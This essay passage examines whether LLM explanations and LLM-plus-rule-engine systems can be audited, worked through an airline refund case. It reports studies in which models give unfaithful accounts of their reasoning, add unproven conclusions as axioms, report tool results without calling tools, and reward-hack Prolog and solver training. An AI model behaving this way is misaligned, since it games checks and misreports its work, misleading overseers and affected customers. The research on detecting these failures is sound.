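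The model worked along parallel paths. On one path, features for "near 36" and "near 60" activated a feature for a sum near 92. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sums. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995, because the journal had started around 1960. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the model was using these features to calculate.

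The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word, and after it answered, they asked how it had got there. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the one-word answer and found the same features as before.

The reply is partly right, because the model does look up 6 plus 9 in a memorised table, as many people do. But it used a rough estimate instead of carrying, as the school method does. Nobody could have found the mistake in the reply by checking the arithmetic, since the school method also gives 95.

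Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learned to add through corrections to its weights. Nothing forced its explanations to match its method. Similarly, the refund LLM would be trained on the airline's records to decide on refunds, but it would learn how airlines justify refusals largely from other text.

This is a single example, which the researchers chose because their method worked on it. Their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and were built from a replacement model that only approximates the original. The prompt also asked for a one-word answer, so the model couldn't write out its working. If it had written out the carrying first, its account might have been true.

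Other LLMs may add differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for each digit position across a wide range of models, which is closer to what children learn at school. The same description of how a model adds could therefore be nearly true of one LLM and false of another, and readers couldn't tell which from the wording. The accuracy of explanations can also vary within one model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its features included the intermediate step it had written down. When it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no sign of any calculation.

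### Whether LLMs can report their own processes

More recent tests are kinder to self-explanation. If an explanation is true, it should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it:

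gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 100% means perfect prediction, and zero means the explanation didn't help. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' average gains ranged from 11% to about 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decided.

However, most of that information did not depend on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Among the leading models of five families, this preserved about nine tenths of the gain, which fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%.

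Some explanations misled all five predicting models into the wrong answer. This happened in about 7% of cases for the most capable models and up to 15% for the smallest. In one moral dilemma, a vehicle could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average gain may offer too little assurance where the worst case matters. By contrast, anyone who has R1 to R3 can predict the engine's decision on every combination of facts, a gain of 100%.

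Researchers disagree about whether the small advantage of self-explanation comes from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model about its own state. The models sometimes answered accurately, but according to the paper, apparent introspection is often an illusion.

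Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tried a version of this on four models with published weights and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported tampering in these trials too, so they may have been detecting that something was odd without distinguishing a change to their internal state from an unusual prompt. Singh and colleagues could not test the original Claude models. They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activity, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well or better.

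They want evidence that a model represents its own states as such, whereas Ana needs only a true report, however the model arrives at it. By her standard, training seems to help. Singh and colleagues describe work by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to weigh the factors in a decision by randomly chosen amounts. The models then reported those amounts accurately, even though they could not have inferred them from the questions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to explain their own workings did so better than other models trained to explain those same workings. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that when a model's behaviour drifted during such training, its explanations matched the new behaviour better than they matched the fixed answers it was learning from.

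Other results are less encouraging. The fine-tuned models in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) could identify which factors had influenced a decision but struggled to mention them when explaining it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds that leading models have some access to how they make decisions, even without special training, but that this access doesn't carry over easily between tasks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that such access is possible for certain tasks but not reliable in general. For example, models are no better at predicting the setting that controls the randomness of their own output than at predicting other models' settings.

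*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people also give false reasons for their choices. The engine's reasons, however, come from the steps it carried out. Better training could make an LLM's reports more reliable, but the airline would still need to check whether the report was true in Ana's case. That requires comparing the report with the model's internal process, which researchers can still read only in part.

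### What MYCIN could not explain

Rule-based systems have a different problem, which became clear with MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics. When it prompted a doctor for a fact, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed the fact. In one consultation, it prompted the doctor to say whether a patient was a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection). As the doctor kept typing WHY, the replies moved to whether the patient's immune system was suppressed, then to whether he was taking steroids, and finally to which bacteria were causing his meningitis, and each reply accurately described the program's process.

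*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of Clancey's 1983 article, describes an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The program's replies conveyed surprisingly little. One rule barred the program from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but MYCIN had no record of this reason, so it could display the rule but not justify it.

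The program could prescribe correctly without the link between tetracycline and teeth, which is the same for every child, so the doctors were not careless in leaving it out. When the researchers asked doctors to justify rules they followed themselves, the doctors often couldn't.

Some of MYCIN's true explanations were also useless. Its rules were numbered in the order people had entered them, and it tried the rules relevant to a question in that order. If a doctor wanted to know why it had asked about alcoholism before steroids, the true answer might be that the alcoholism rule had a lower number.

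Clancey's work suggested a partial remedy. Another program linked MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which organisms enter the body, travel to a site, multiply and cause symptoms. Its explanation for a rule about alcoholism was that alcoholics can breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs and have low resistance, and the reader had to fill in the rest. A fuller account could continue down to chemistry, so how much to include depends on what the reader already knows and why she is asking.

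People can also get these deeper reasons wrong. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited the explanation, but the sign is still useful. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey no longer regarded such justifications as objective proof that a rule was correct. He called them "post-hoc design rationales", which help people understand why somebody wrote a rule and how to improve it.

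Ana, like Clancey's students, learns the rule but not the reason for it. The airline may have set the limit at 14 days because it usually needs two weeks to resell a seat. If she knew that, she could point out that her flight sold out the day after she cancelled. But R1 contains only the number. The airline could attach a note to the rule giving its purpose, author and date. Without such a note, the refund LLM couldn't learn the purpose either, because past decisions show where refunds stop but not what the limit is for. It would probably still produce a plausible reason if asked.

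### The right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act gives some people the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that made the decision must provide them. As AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out, the right applies when the organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

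This right, like the record-keeping duty, probably doesn't cover Ana's refund. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not postpone it. But according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify such systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, as does the record-keeping duty, so probably no one can rely on the right before then. AlgoSoc adds that the right is overshadowed by an equivalent one in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

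Suppose, though, that Ana applies for a job at the airline. Employment is one of the high-risk fields. An LLM extracts facts from her application, and an engine rejects her because she has 10 months' experience and the rules require 14. The engine's log contains the main elements of the decision, but few applicants would find it clear, and it doesn't show whether a person reviewed the result. To comply with the article, somebody would have to write her a plain-language explanation based on the log and on how the airline uses the software.

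If an LLM had made the whole decision, the airline could still describe the system's role truthfully. To explain the main elements of the decision, it would have to rely on the LLM's own account or on a copy of the kind Rudin criticises, and either might be perfectly clear but false. Ana would learn nothing about the airline's actual decision from a false reason. However, Article 86 doesn't specify how closely an explanation must match the process, so a company might argue that a plausible one is enough.

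*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A letter based on the log would let Ana point out that the LLM had missed a job on her CV. But to argue that the 14-month requirement is unreasonable, she would need to know its purpose, and the article does not clearly oblige the airline to tell her.

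## Whether a separate module opens the whole system to inspection

Suppose Ana attaches a note from her physiotherapist advising her not to fly with an injured back. R2 grants a refund to a passenger with a medical certificate but doesn't specify who has to sign it. The LLM has to enter "certificate = yes" or "certificate = no" before the engine can apply R2. Because Ana gave only ten days' notice, that entry determines whether she gets a refund.

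How much an inspectable engine helps people inspect the whole system depends on what passes between the engine and the LLM, as with the doctor's letter that the LLM failed to recognise.

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides this kind of pipeline into three steps. An LLM formalises the question, a solver decides it, and an LLM reports the result in ordinary language. The solver may supply a proof that its verdict is correct, but the proof covers only the middle step. If the LLM can choose its own tools, it also decides whether to call the solver.

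### What the LLM translates

Formalisation is simple in the refund engine because people wrote its rules in advance and the LLM supplies only three facts. In many experimental systems, the LLM also writes new rules for each problem, which gives it more opportunities to make mistakes.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 short logic problems from English into Lean and then try to prove or refute each problem's conclusion. Lean checks the proof, but it can't check whether the translation matches the English. When the models did both jobs in one pass, they usually reported failure if they couldn't find a proof, and the researchers found no systematic cheating. But the models still made translation errors. In a conclusion about "a design by Max", DeepSeek-R1 translated "by" as "adored by" and then answered that the conclusion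 was true, when it was false. An LLM judge missed the change in meaning.

Kim and colleagues also tried locking the translation before the model started on the proof. GPT-5 still added axioms to the locked translation in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the added axiom was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. Comparing the two stages exposes such additions immediately. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the locked translation, but some of its translations were already wrong, and comparing the stages did not reveal those errors.

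Legal texts present a problem much closer to Ana's. *Know Your Limits* (2026) finds that formalisation is the main bottleneck when LLMs and solvers work on these texts together. Often the solver couldn't derive a conclusion because the translation lacked a linking assumption, which LLMs reasoning alone had supplied without stating. Instructing the LLM to state its assumptions did not fix this. "A physiotherapist's note is a medical certificate" is one such assumption. If the LLM enters "certificate = yes", it has made the assumption, but the engine's log doesn't record it.

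The engine still makes the auditor's work easier. She can't see how the LLM arrived at the entry, but she can check the entry against the note, and she knows that the dispute is about that one entry. If the LLM had decided the whole case, she would have only a refusal, which might come from how the LLM read the note, did the arithmetic or interpreted the policy.

### Whether the LLM calls the module and uses its answer

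An LLM that can choose its tools may not use the module. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes mistakes by LLM agents, including one in which a model reported results without having called any tool. In another case, a tool was unavailable, and GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash silently substituted an unsuitable one, while five other models declined to. These are hand-picked cases, so they don't show how often this happens. But a customer who received such an answer couldn't tell that the module hadn't been used.

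An LLM may call a tool and then disregard the result. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models trained to write and run computer code while solving mathematics problems. They used an LLM to examine more than 32,000 cases. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's output, and in more than half of all conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. In every combination of model and dataset they tested, at least 15% of errors occurred because the model ignored a correct result. One problem required the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18.

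Other models defer to tools too much. The four models tested in *MemToC* (2026) followed correct tool results 86% to 93% of the time. When both the tool and the model's own knowledge were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer 78% to 86% of the time. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted corrupted search results about half the time. They did so on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without a search. These tools were different from the code in Xu and colleagues' study, so the findings don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that LLMs don't reliably accept a tool's answer, and that when they do, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

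Reporting a simple verdict is much easier. When Huang and Deng gave five small open models a solver's verdict to report, four of them always reported it correctly, and the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed it in four of 240 cases. Misleading text in the material the models read caused far more reversals.

For refunds, the airline can use ordinary software instead of the LLM to send every case to the engine and copy its verdict into the letter. Huang and Deng recommend this kind of direct output wherever the answer follows from the verdict. This is harder with a general assistant, which has to work out whether a customer's message is about a refund before anything can call the refund engine.

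### A model that learned to bypass Prolog

Training can lead an LLM to call a symbolic module without relying on it for the reasoning. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, wanted reasoning that people could audit, so they trained a model with three billion weights to solve school mathematics problems by writing programs in Prolog. A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, and an engine derives what follows from them. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem several times and training favours the attempts that receive the most reward.

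The researchers compared several prompts and three sets of rewards. The simplest set rewarded correct answers, Prolog syntax and the right format. The fullest set also rewarded programs that contained real Prolog structure and resembled reference solutions, and reduced the reward for programs that merely stated a number. To count as structurally valid, a program needed at least one arithmetic constraint and at least one predicate (a named relation) besides the one that returns the answer.

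The model trained on 1,750 problems. The results below are for 375 others. The model had up to 20 attempts at each, ending with the first that produced a number.

| Prompt | Rewards | Correct answers | Structurally valid programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered reasoning steps | Simplest | 89.87% | 1.60% |
| Numbered reasoning steps | Fullest | 83.73% | 89.60% |
| Review before writing code | Simplest | 88.53% | 1.33% |
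| Review before writing code | Fullest | 87.73% | 91.47% |

With the simplest rewards and the numbered steps, the model did its intermediate reasoning in prose and left only the final calculation to Prolog. Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the model earned its reward without reasoning as they intended. A refund LLM that wrote its own programs could do the same. It could conclude in prose that Ana should get nothing, then send the engine a single line that returns "refuse". The log would contain a valid program and a correct result, but the reasons would be in a chain of thought that might not be faithful.

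The fuller rewards lowered accuracy by about six percentage points with one prompt in the table and by less than one with the other. When the model had only one attempt at each problem, the losses were about 21 points and two points. Mellgren and colleagues also credit the fullest rewards with raising structural validity from 49.60% to 94.67% under a third prompt, which required a named predicate for every number. But their detailed results give both figures for the simplest rewards, the first with one attempt and the second with up to 20. With up to 20 attempts, the fullest rewards lowered validity under that prompt to 90.40%, and accuracy fell from 66.93% to 62.40%. The two prompts in the table are therefore better evidence that rewards can move reasoning into Prolog. Even there, the measure is lenient, since a program could include a constraint and an extra predicate and still take its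 most important number from the prose.

When language models write programs to solve problems, larger models bypass the programs less often. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) told three reasoning models to write programs for scheduling, logic and planning problems and leave the solving to the programs. In 85% of 2,000 cases, the models did some of the solving in their chain of thought anyway, for example by trying out meeting times. Most programs then computed the answer afresh, but 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran used something from the answer in the chain of thought, and 47 of these just printed that answer.

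Tests of a program's output can't detect that it printed the answer from the chain of thought instead of computing one, if that answer is right. All 26 printed answers known to be correct passed. When the chain of thought had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, while 32% of the 84 that computed an answer independently were.

Warnings in the prompt reduced this unwanted solving by only about a quarter. For two kinds of scheduling problem, Amonkar and colleagues instead replaced names, times and places with placeholders and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This cut the amount of solving in the chain of thought by 97%, with no loss of accuracy. The airline's LLM has to see Ana's email, but the airline could similarly withhold R1 to R3. An LLM that only has to list facts will be less able to settle on a refusal first and then choose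 facts to match, though it could still guess that a certificate matters for a refund.

### Right answers from wrong formulas

It is possible to reward a faithful translation directly. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, trained a model with nine billion weights to translate logic puzzles into formulas and pass them to a solver. (This is Jialiang Sun, not Ron Sun.) Each puzzle lists some constraints and requires a yes or no on whether they can all hold at once. There were 1,575 puzzles for training and 525 for testing. The makers of the puzzles had generated each one from a formula, so Sun and Meel could compare the model's formula with the original. They added up four rewards:

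reward = format + answer + tool + equivalence

A readable format earned 0.1, and so did code that ran with the assigned solver. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer cost slightly more than 1. The model earned another 1 if its formula *F* was logically equivalent to the original *G*, meaning that no situation makes one true and the other false. A solver can test this by checking that nothing satisfies:

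(F and not G) or (G and not F)

The trained model answered 97.2% of the test puzzles correctly, and 94.0% of its formulas were equivalent to the originals. When Sun and Meel left out the equivalence reward, accuracy was 91.2% and equivalence only 80.6%. In some cases, the model's program only loaded the solver and printed a message saying so, which earned the 0.1 reward for using a tool. A log would still record a call to the solver, even though the solver had not solved anything.

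A wrong formula can still produce the right answer. Suppose a puzzle requires Ann or Bob, but not both, to attend a meeting, and asks whether this is possible. If the model leaves "but not both" out of the formula, the solver still correctly answers "yes", even though the formula wrongly allows both to attend.

Subtracting the equivalence rate from the accuracy gives the minimum share of puzzles with a right answer but a wrong formula. This minimum was 3.2% when the model trained with the equivalence reward and 10.6% without it. These shares are exact if every equivalent formula led to a right answer. In that case, 53% of the wrong formulas gave the right answer with the reward and 55% without it, close to the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Someone who checked only the answers would therefore miss roughly half of the wrong translations.

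Refund decisions also have two outcomes, so a misread fact can still lead to the correct decision. If the LLM misreads Ana's standard fare as basic, the engine still correctly refuses her, because she gave only ten days' notice, and nobody has a reason to look for the error. If the airline then reduces the notice period to seven days, the engine refuses a refund that the new R1 grants. The programmer's forecast would be wrong too, because she runs the new rules on the facts in last year's log, including the misread ones.

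The airline can't copy Sun and Meel's reward directly, because its emails did not come from formulas. Staff would have to read a sample of emails and record the correct facts for each one. This is manageable for three facts but much more work for a policy that depends on 40.

### Symbols with the wrong meaning

To save that work, the airline might train the LLM on past decisions alone. The LLM would extract facts, the engine would apply the rules, and training would reward the LLM whenever the engine's decision matched the staff's. This can produce a *reasoning shortcut*, in which a system gives correct outputs that obey its rules, but its symbols don't mean what their names suggest. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses an example from Marconato and colleagues in which a car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that systematically confuses the two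 will still stop every time it should.

R1 has the same weakness, because it requires both enough notice and a standard fare. Suppose the engine received these as two yes-or-no facts, and the LLM learned to enter each under the other's name. Every decision would still be correct. But Ana, who has a standard fare and gave too little notice, would appear in the log as a passenger with enough notice and a basic fare. Her refusal letter would cite the wrong reason, even though the rules and the engine were correct.

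More past decisions of the same kind would not help, since the swapped facts already fit all of them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes shortcuts as unintended optima, meaning that nothing in training pushes the model away from them. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, nobody can identify the correct concepts from the final outputs alone. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), a shortcut is possible whenever the rules allow wrong concepts to produce the right output, and this affects many designs that combine networks with rules.

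Developers can search the rules for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes a way to look for alternative meanings that satisfy the same constraints, and to add constraints until only the intended meanings fit. This may take too long for large sets of rules, because proving that there are no shortcuts is a coNP-complete problem, and nobody knows a method that is always fast for such problems. The airline's policy is small enough to check by hand. Passing the engine the actual number of days would also make the swap easy to notice, because anyone can compare a number with two dates.

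These studies mostly concern networks that learn their concepts during training. An LLM can already distinguish a fare from a date, so it is unlikely to swap them outright, and a gradual drift in what its entries mean is more plausible. If staff had often made exceptions for passengers who were ill, training on their decisions might teach the LLM to enter "certificate = yes" for anyone who sounded unwell. The entry would then mean "staff would probably pay", and R2 would still be readable but would no longer be about certificates.

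### Clarion with LLMs

Ron Sun's own design has several of these problems. In the 2025 version of Clarion, the symbolic level and the LLMs exchange messages in natural language, which Sun considers the most natural medium for LLMs. An auditor could read every message, but a message such as "she has a note from a health professional" doesn't settle whether R2 applies. Something has to translate it into a condition that a rule can test, which is the step that was opaque in Ana's case. After that, the symbolic level can be exact, because Sun allows it to use almost any inference engine, including a theorem prover.

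A bigger difficulty is that Clarion chooses randomly between the rules and an LLM for actions and metacognition. In the original version, the odds depended on how well each level had performed. Suppose the rules have an 80% chance of deciding whether a passenger gets a refund. The airline has fine-tuned the LLM on the old policy, as Sun's top-down learning allows, and then changes the 14 in R1 to 7. The rules now grant Ana a refund, but the LLM may still refuse her until someone retrains it. If the LLM would refuse her, she has an 80% chance of getting her money. The programmer who made the edit can no longer promise refunds to all the passengers in the seven changed combinations.

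In Clarion's reasoning subsystem, both levels work on a problem at once, and an LLM can then combine their results into one answer. The auditor may then be unable to tell which parts of the answer came from a rule. Sun also allows an inference engine to combine the results, which would be easier to follow.

Some of the explicit rules may come from an LLM. Clarion can extract rules from an LLM's behaviour or prompt the LLM for them, partly so that explanations are available when needed. The extraction may consider only part of the information that the LLM used. The rules are easy to read, but they still come from the LLM's weights, and as explanations of what the LLM did, they are open to Rudin's objection to simplified copies.

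Clarion records what it does in an explicit episodic memory, which stores situations, actions and feedback with time stamps. But Sun modelled this memory on human memory, so its records fade. Once a task is complete, failed attempts, which an auditor might well want to see, fade faster than the final one.

Adding an explicit level is therefore not enough to make a whole system trackable or controllable. This doesn't count against Clarion as a theory of the mind, since people also mix rules with hunches. A developer could keep both levels but combine them differently, for example by letting a rule decide whenever one applies and logging which level acted. Sun's design allows this, because the symbolic level may check or replace the LLM's results.

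### Moving the boundary

In *Beyond Monolithic Models*, Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) propose a stricter way to connect learned and symbolic parts, which they call a *symbolic seam*. Anything that crosses the seam must have a declared structure that people can inspect. The constraints that apply there are stored separately and versioned, so staff can change or revert them without retraining a model. The system records the checks it makes at each crossing. A change on one side should have limited effects on the other, unless the interface itself changes.

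Their example is a company assistant that starts workflows such as approvals. If the approval rules are scattered through its prompts, a change to one rule is hard to test. If the rules are in a separate module, engineers can make the change in a new version of the constraints and rerun the checks at the module's boundary.

The airline's three facts already come close to this, but the choice of facts matters. It could replace the "certificate" entry with two that require less judgement:

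```
days         whole number, 0 to 365                      10
fare         basic / standard                            standard
signed by    doctor / physiotherapist / other / nobody   physiotherapist
evidence     passage copied from the document            "should not fly"
```

It would then add a rule to the engine, such as "a document counts as a medical certificate if a doctor signed it". A written policy now determines whether a physiotherapist's note counts, and the airline can publish that policy and Ana can dispute it. The LLM still has to work out who signed the note, but anyone can check its answer against the signature. The software can pass anything marked "other" to a member of staff.

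Schuler and colleagues acknowledge that a seam makes the declared interface checkable but doesn't guarantee all the reasoning beyond it. The engine can reject "days = 400" as impossible, but it will accept "days = 20" when the right number is ten. They present seams as a research direction and report no experiment, so it is unknown how well seams would work in a large system.

Another remedy tests the translation without needing a correct version for comparison. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have an LLM turn a statement into logic, translate the logic back into English, and turn that English into logic again. A formal tool then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, the method tries to find and repair the faulty step. The researchers applied it to two Texas legal codes, on transport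 and on parks and wildlife, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Rules that still failed the check after repair showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed.

This would help the airline translate a long policy into rules, but it would not catch the error in Ana's case. Suppose the LLM wrongly enters "certificate = yes" for the physiotherapist's note. Translating the entry back into English gives "the passenger has a medical certificate", and translating that sentence again gives "certificate = yes". The two entries match because the first translation dropped the word "physiotherapist".

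A person who compares the entry with the note would catch it. Reviewers do better with a readable and reliable account of what they are approving. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied the policies that determine who may use which parts of a cloud computing system. Their tool works out formally which requests a policy allows, has an LLM simplify the description, and rejects simplifications that are not close enough to the original. In a user study, it raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task. Some commercial tools also support this kind of review. According to *VERAFI* (2025), Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use a method that stores each formal rule with a version in ordinary language.

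Staff can review R1 to R3 once and rely on them until the policy changes. But every email contains new facts, and if staff had to check them all, the airline would save little by using an LLM. It could instead send Ana the extracted facts and let her correct them before the engine decides. She knows her fare and who signed her note, and she has good reason to point out a mistake that would cost her the refund. Passengers are less likely to report mistakes in their favour, so staff would still need to check a sample of the refunds the airline pays.

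## What happens when symbolic procedures are put into the weights

Many of the problems with Ana's physiotherapist's note arise where the LLM passes facts to the engine. The airline could try to remove this handoff by putting the engine's procedure into the LLM's own weights, which Sun advises against. It could train the LLM to imitate the engine, or use a compiler to write the procedure directly into the weights. Researchers have tried both, and they know far more about what the network is doing when the procedure is compiled than when it is learned.

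### Training a model to imitate a solver

A logic solver accepts only well-formed input, so if an LLM gets the syntax wrong, the solver returns no answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid this problem in *Language Models can be Logical Solvers*. They had Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, translate puzzles from a standard test called ProofWriter, and only 17% of its translations would run. For a model specialised in code, the figure was 71%.

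Their own model, LoGiPT, writes out a solver's steps instead of calling one. To get training data, they had GPT-4 translate puzzles and ran the translations through pyke, an existing solver that normally outputs only its verdict. They changed pyke's code so that it printed which rule it applied, whom it applied the rule to, which new fact followed, and where an attempt failed. After discarding the translations that wouldn't run, they had 41,433 worked examples from ProofWriter and 15,940 from a second test, PrOntoQA.

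In one example, Dave is furry, blue and white. All furry people are quiet, and anyone who is blue and quiet is green. The training text shows each step in order, first that Dave is quiet by the first rule, then that he is green by the second. The statement "Dave is not green" is therefore false.

The best version of LoGiPT answered 89.5% of the ProofWriter questions correctly, compared with 79.7% for GPT-4 with a real solver. On PrOntoQA, the best version scored 96.4%, and the best system with a solver scored 85.0%. The comparison favors LoGiPT, because it had been trained on thousands of puzzles of the same kind, while the other systems were given only a few examples in a prompt. GPT-4 reasoning in ordinary prose, with no solver, scored 98.8% on PrOntoQA.

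Feng and colleagues graded only the final answers, so these scores don't show whether the steps were right. When they deleted every record of a failed attempt from the training text, two of the three versions of LoGiPT improved, so an incomplete account of pyke's work could be at least as good for training as a full one. Training on both tests together lowered the PrOntoQA scores by five to nine percentage points, whereas a real solver doesn't get worse at one set of problems after being used on another.

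The airline could similarly train its LLM on the engine's logs. The LLM would learn to write "test R1, days >= 14, false" before it refused Ana. Unlike the model that Mellgren and colleagues trained to use Prolog, it would have no outside program to call. The official would have a log in the engine's format, but she would still need to know whether its lines affected the decision.

### Models trained on A* search

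Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, studied this question with a procedure simple enough for a program to check every line. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. A*, a standard search algorithm, explores the most promising cells first. It scores each cell *n* by adding the distance from the start, g, to an estimate of the distance still to go, h:

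f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

The estimate here was the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored. It takes the cell with the lowest f, closes it, adds the free neighbouring cells to the list, and repeats until it closes the goal. It can then follow its steps back to get the path.

The researchers had A* print a line whenever it added or closed a cell. If the goal is at (5, 6), a cell at (2, 4) that is three steps from the start gives the line "create 2 4 c3 c5". They then trained transformers from scratch, each with about 380 million weights, on 500,000 mazes, each paired with the trace of A* solving it and the correct path. Given a new maze, a model writes its own trace and then a path.

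A validator replays each trace and rejects it if it has a malformed line, enters a wall, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives. Its list of errors doesn't include closing cells in the wrong order, so a trace it accepts may still depart from A*.

One model learned from mazes without loops, and another from grids with randomly scattered walls. On 1,000 new mazes without loops, the first model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. On new grids with scattered walls, the second model found a correct path 56.2% of the time, and 81.1% of those paths came with a valid trace. When the second model was retrained from different starting weights, the paper lists trace validity as only 58.9%. That may be a percentage of all the mazes rather than of the correct paths, in which case about 91%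 of the correct paths had valid traces.

Traces were valid less often on harder mazes. The researchers trained another model on 50,000 mazes that A* solves in 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of the model's correct paths had valid traces. On mazes where A* needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the model found a correct path only 16.2% of the time, and only 51.8% of those paths had valid traces. A program that runs A* takes longer on harder mazes but follows the same rules.

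One malformed line makes a trace invalid, so an invalid trace may still be mostly right. The clearest evidence against the traces is that in about 8% of the first model's responses across five kinds of maze, the trace followed all of A*'s rules but led to a different path from the one the model gave. In those cases the model cannot simply have taken its answer from the trace.

### Training on traces from the wrong maze

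Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces, so that each training example contained a maze, the A* trace for a different maze, and the correct path for the original maze. The traces still had the right form, but they didn't show how to solve the maze they were paired with. The table gives the share of new mazes for which each model found a correct path.

| Test mazes | Trained without loops, correct traces | Trained without loops, swapped traces | Trained on scattered walls, correct traces | Trained on scattered walls, swapped traces |
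|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | 79.9% | 83.3% | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| No loops, long corridors | 54.0% | 52.6% | 19.9% | 29.0% |
| Caves with open chambers | 0.0% | 11.7% | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Scattered walls | 0.0% | 0.2% | 56.2% | 89.1% |

The models that learned from swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the others on mazes without loops and far better on caves and scattered walls. Writing a trace did help, since a model trained on the same loop-free mazes with only the answers found a correct path just 10% of the time. But the trace didn't have to be about the right maze to help. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens may act as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not people can make sense of them.

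The traces' consistency seems to have mattered more than their meaning. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell when the researchers swapped some of the traces and recovered when they swapped all of them.

They also trained the models further with reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the scattered-walls model with correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The loop-free model's accuracy rose to 89.6% while validity stayed at about 98%, so accuracy can improve without validity falling. The same group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), argues that there is little reason to expect rewards for correct outcomes to make traces more valid.

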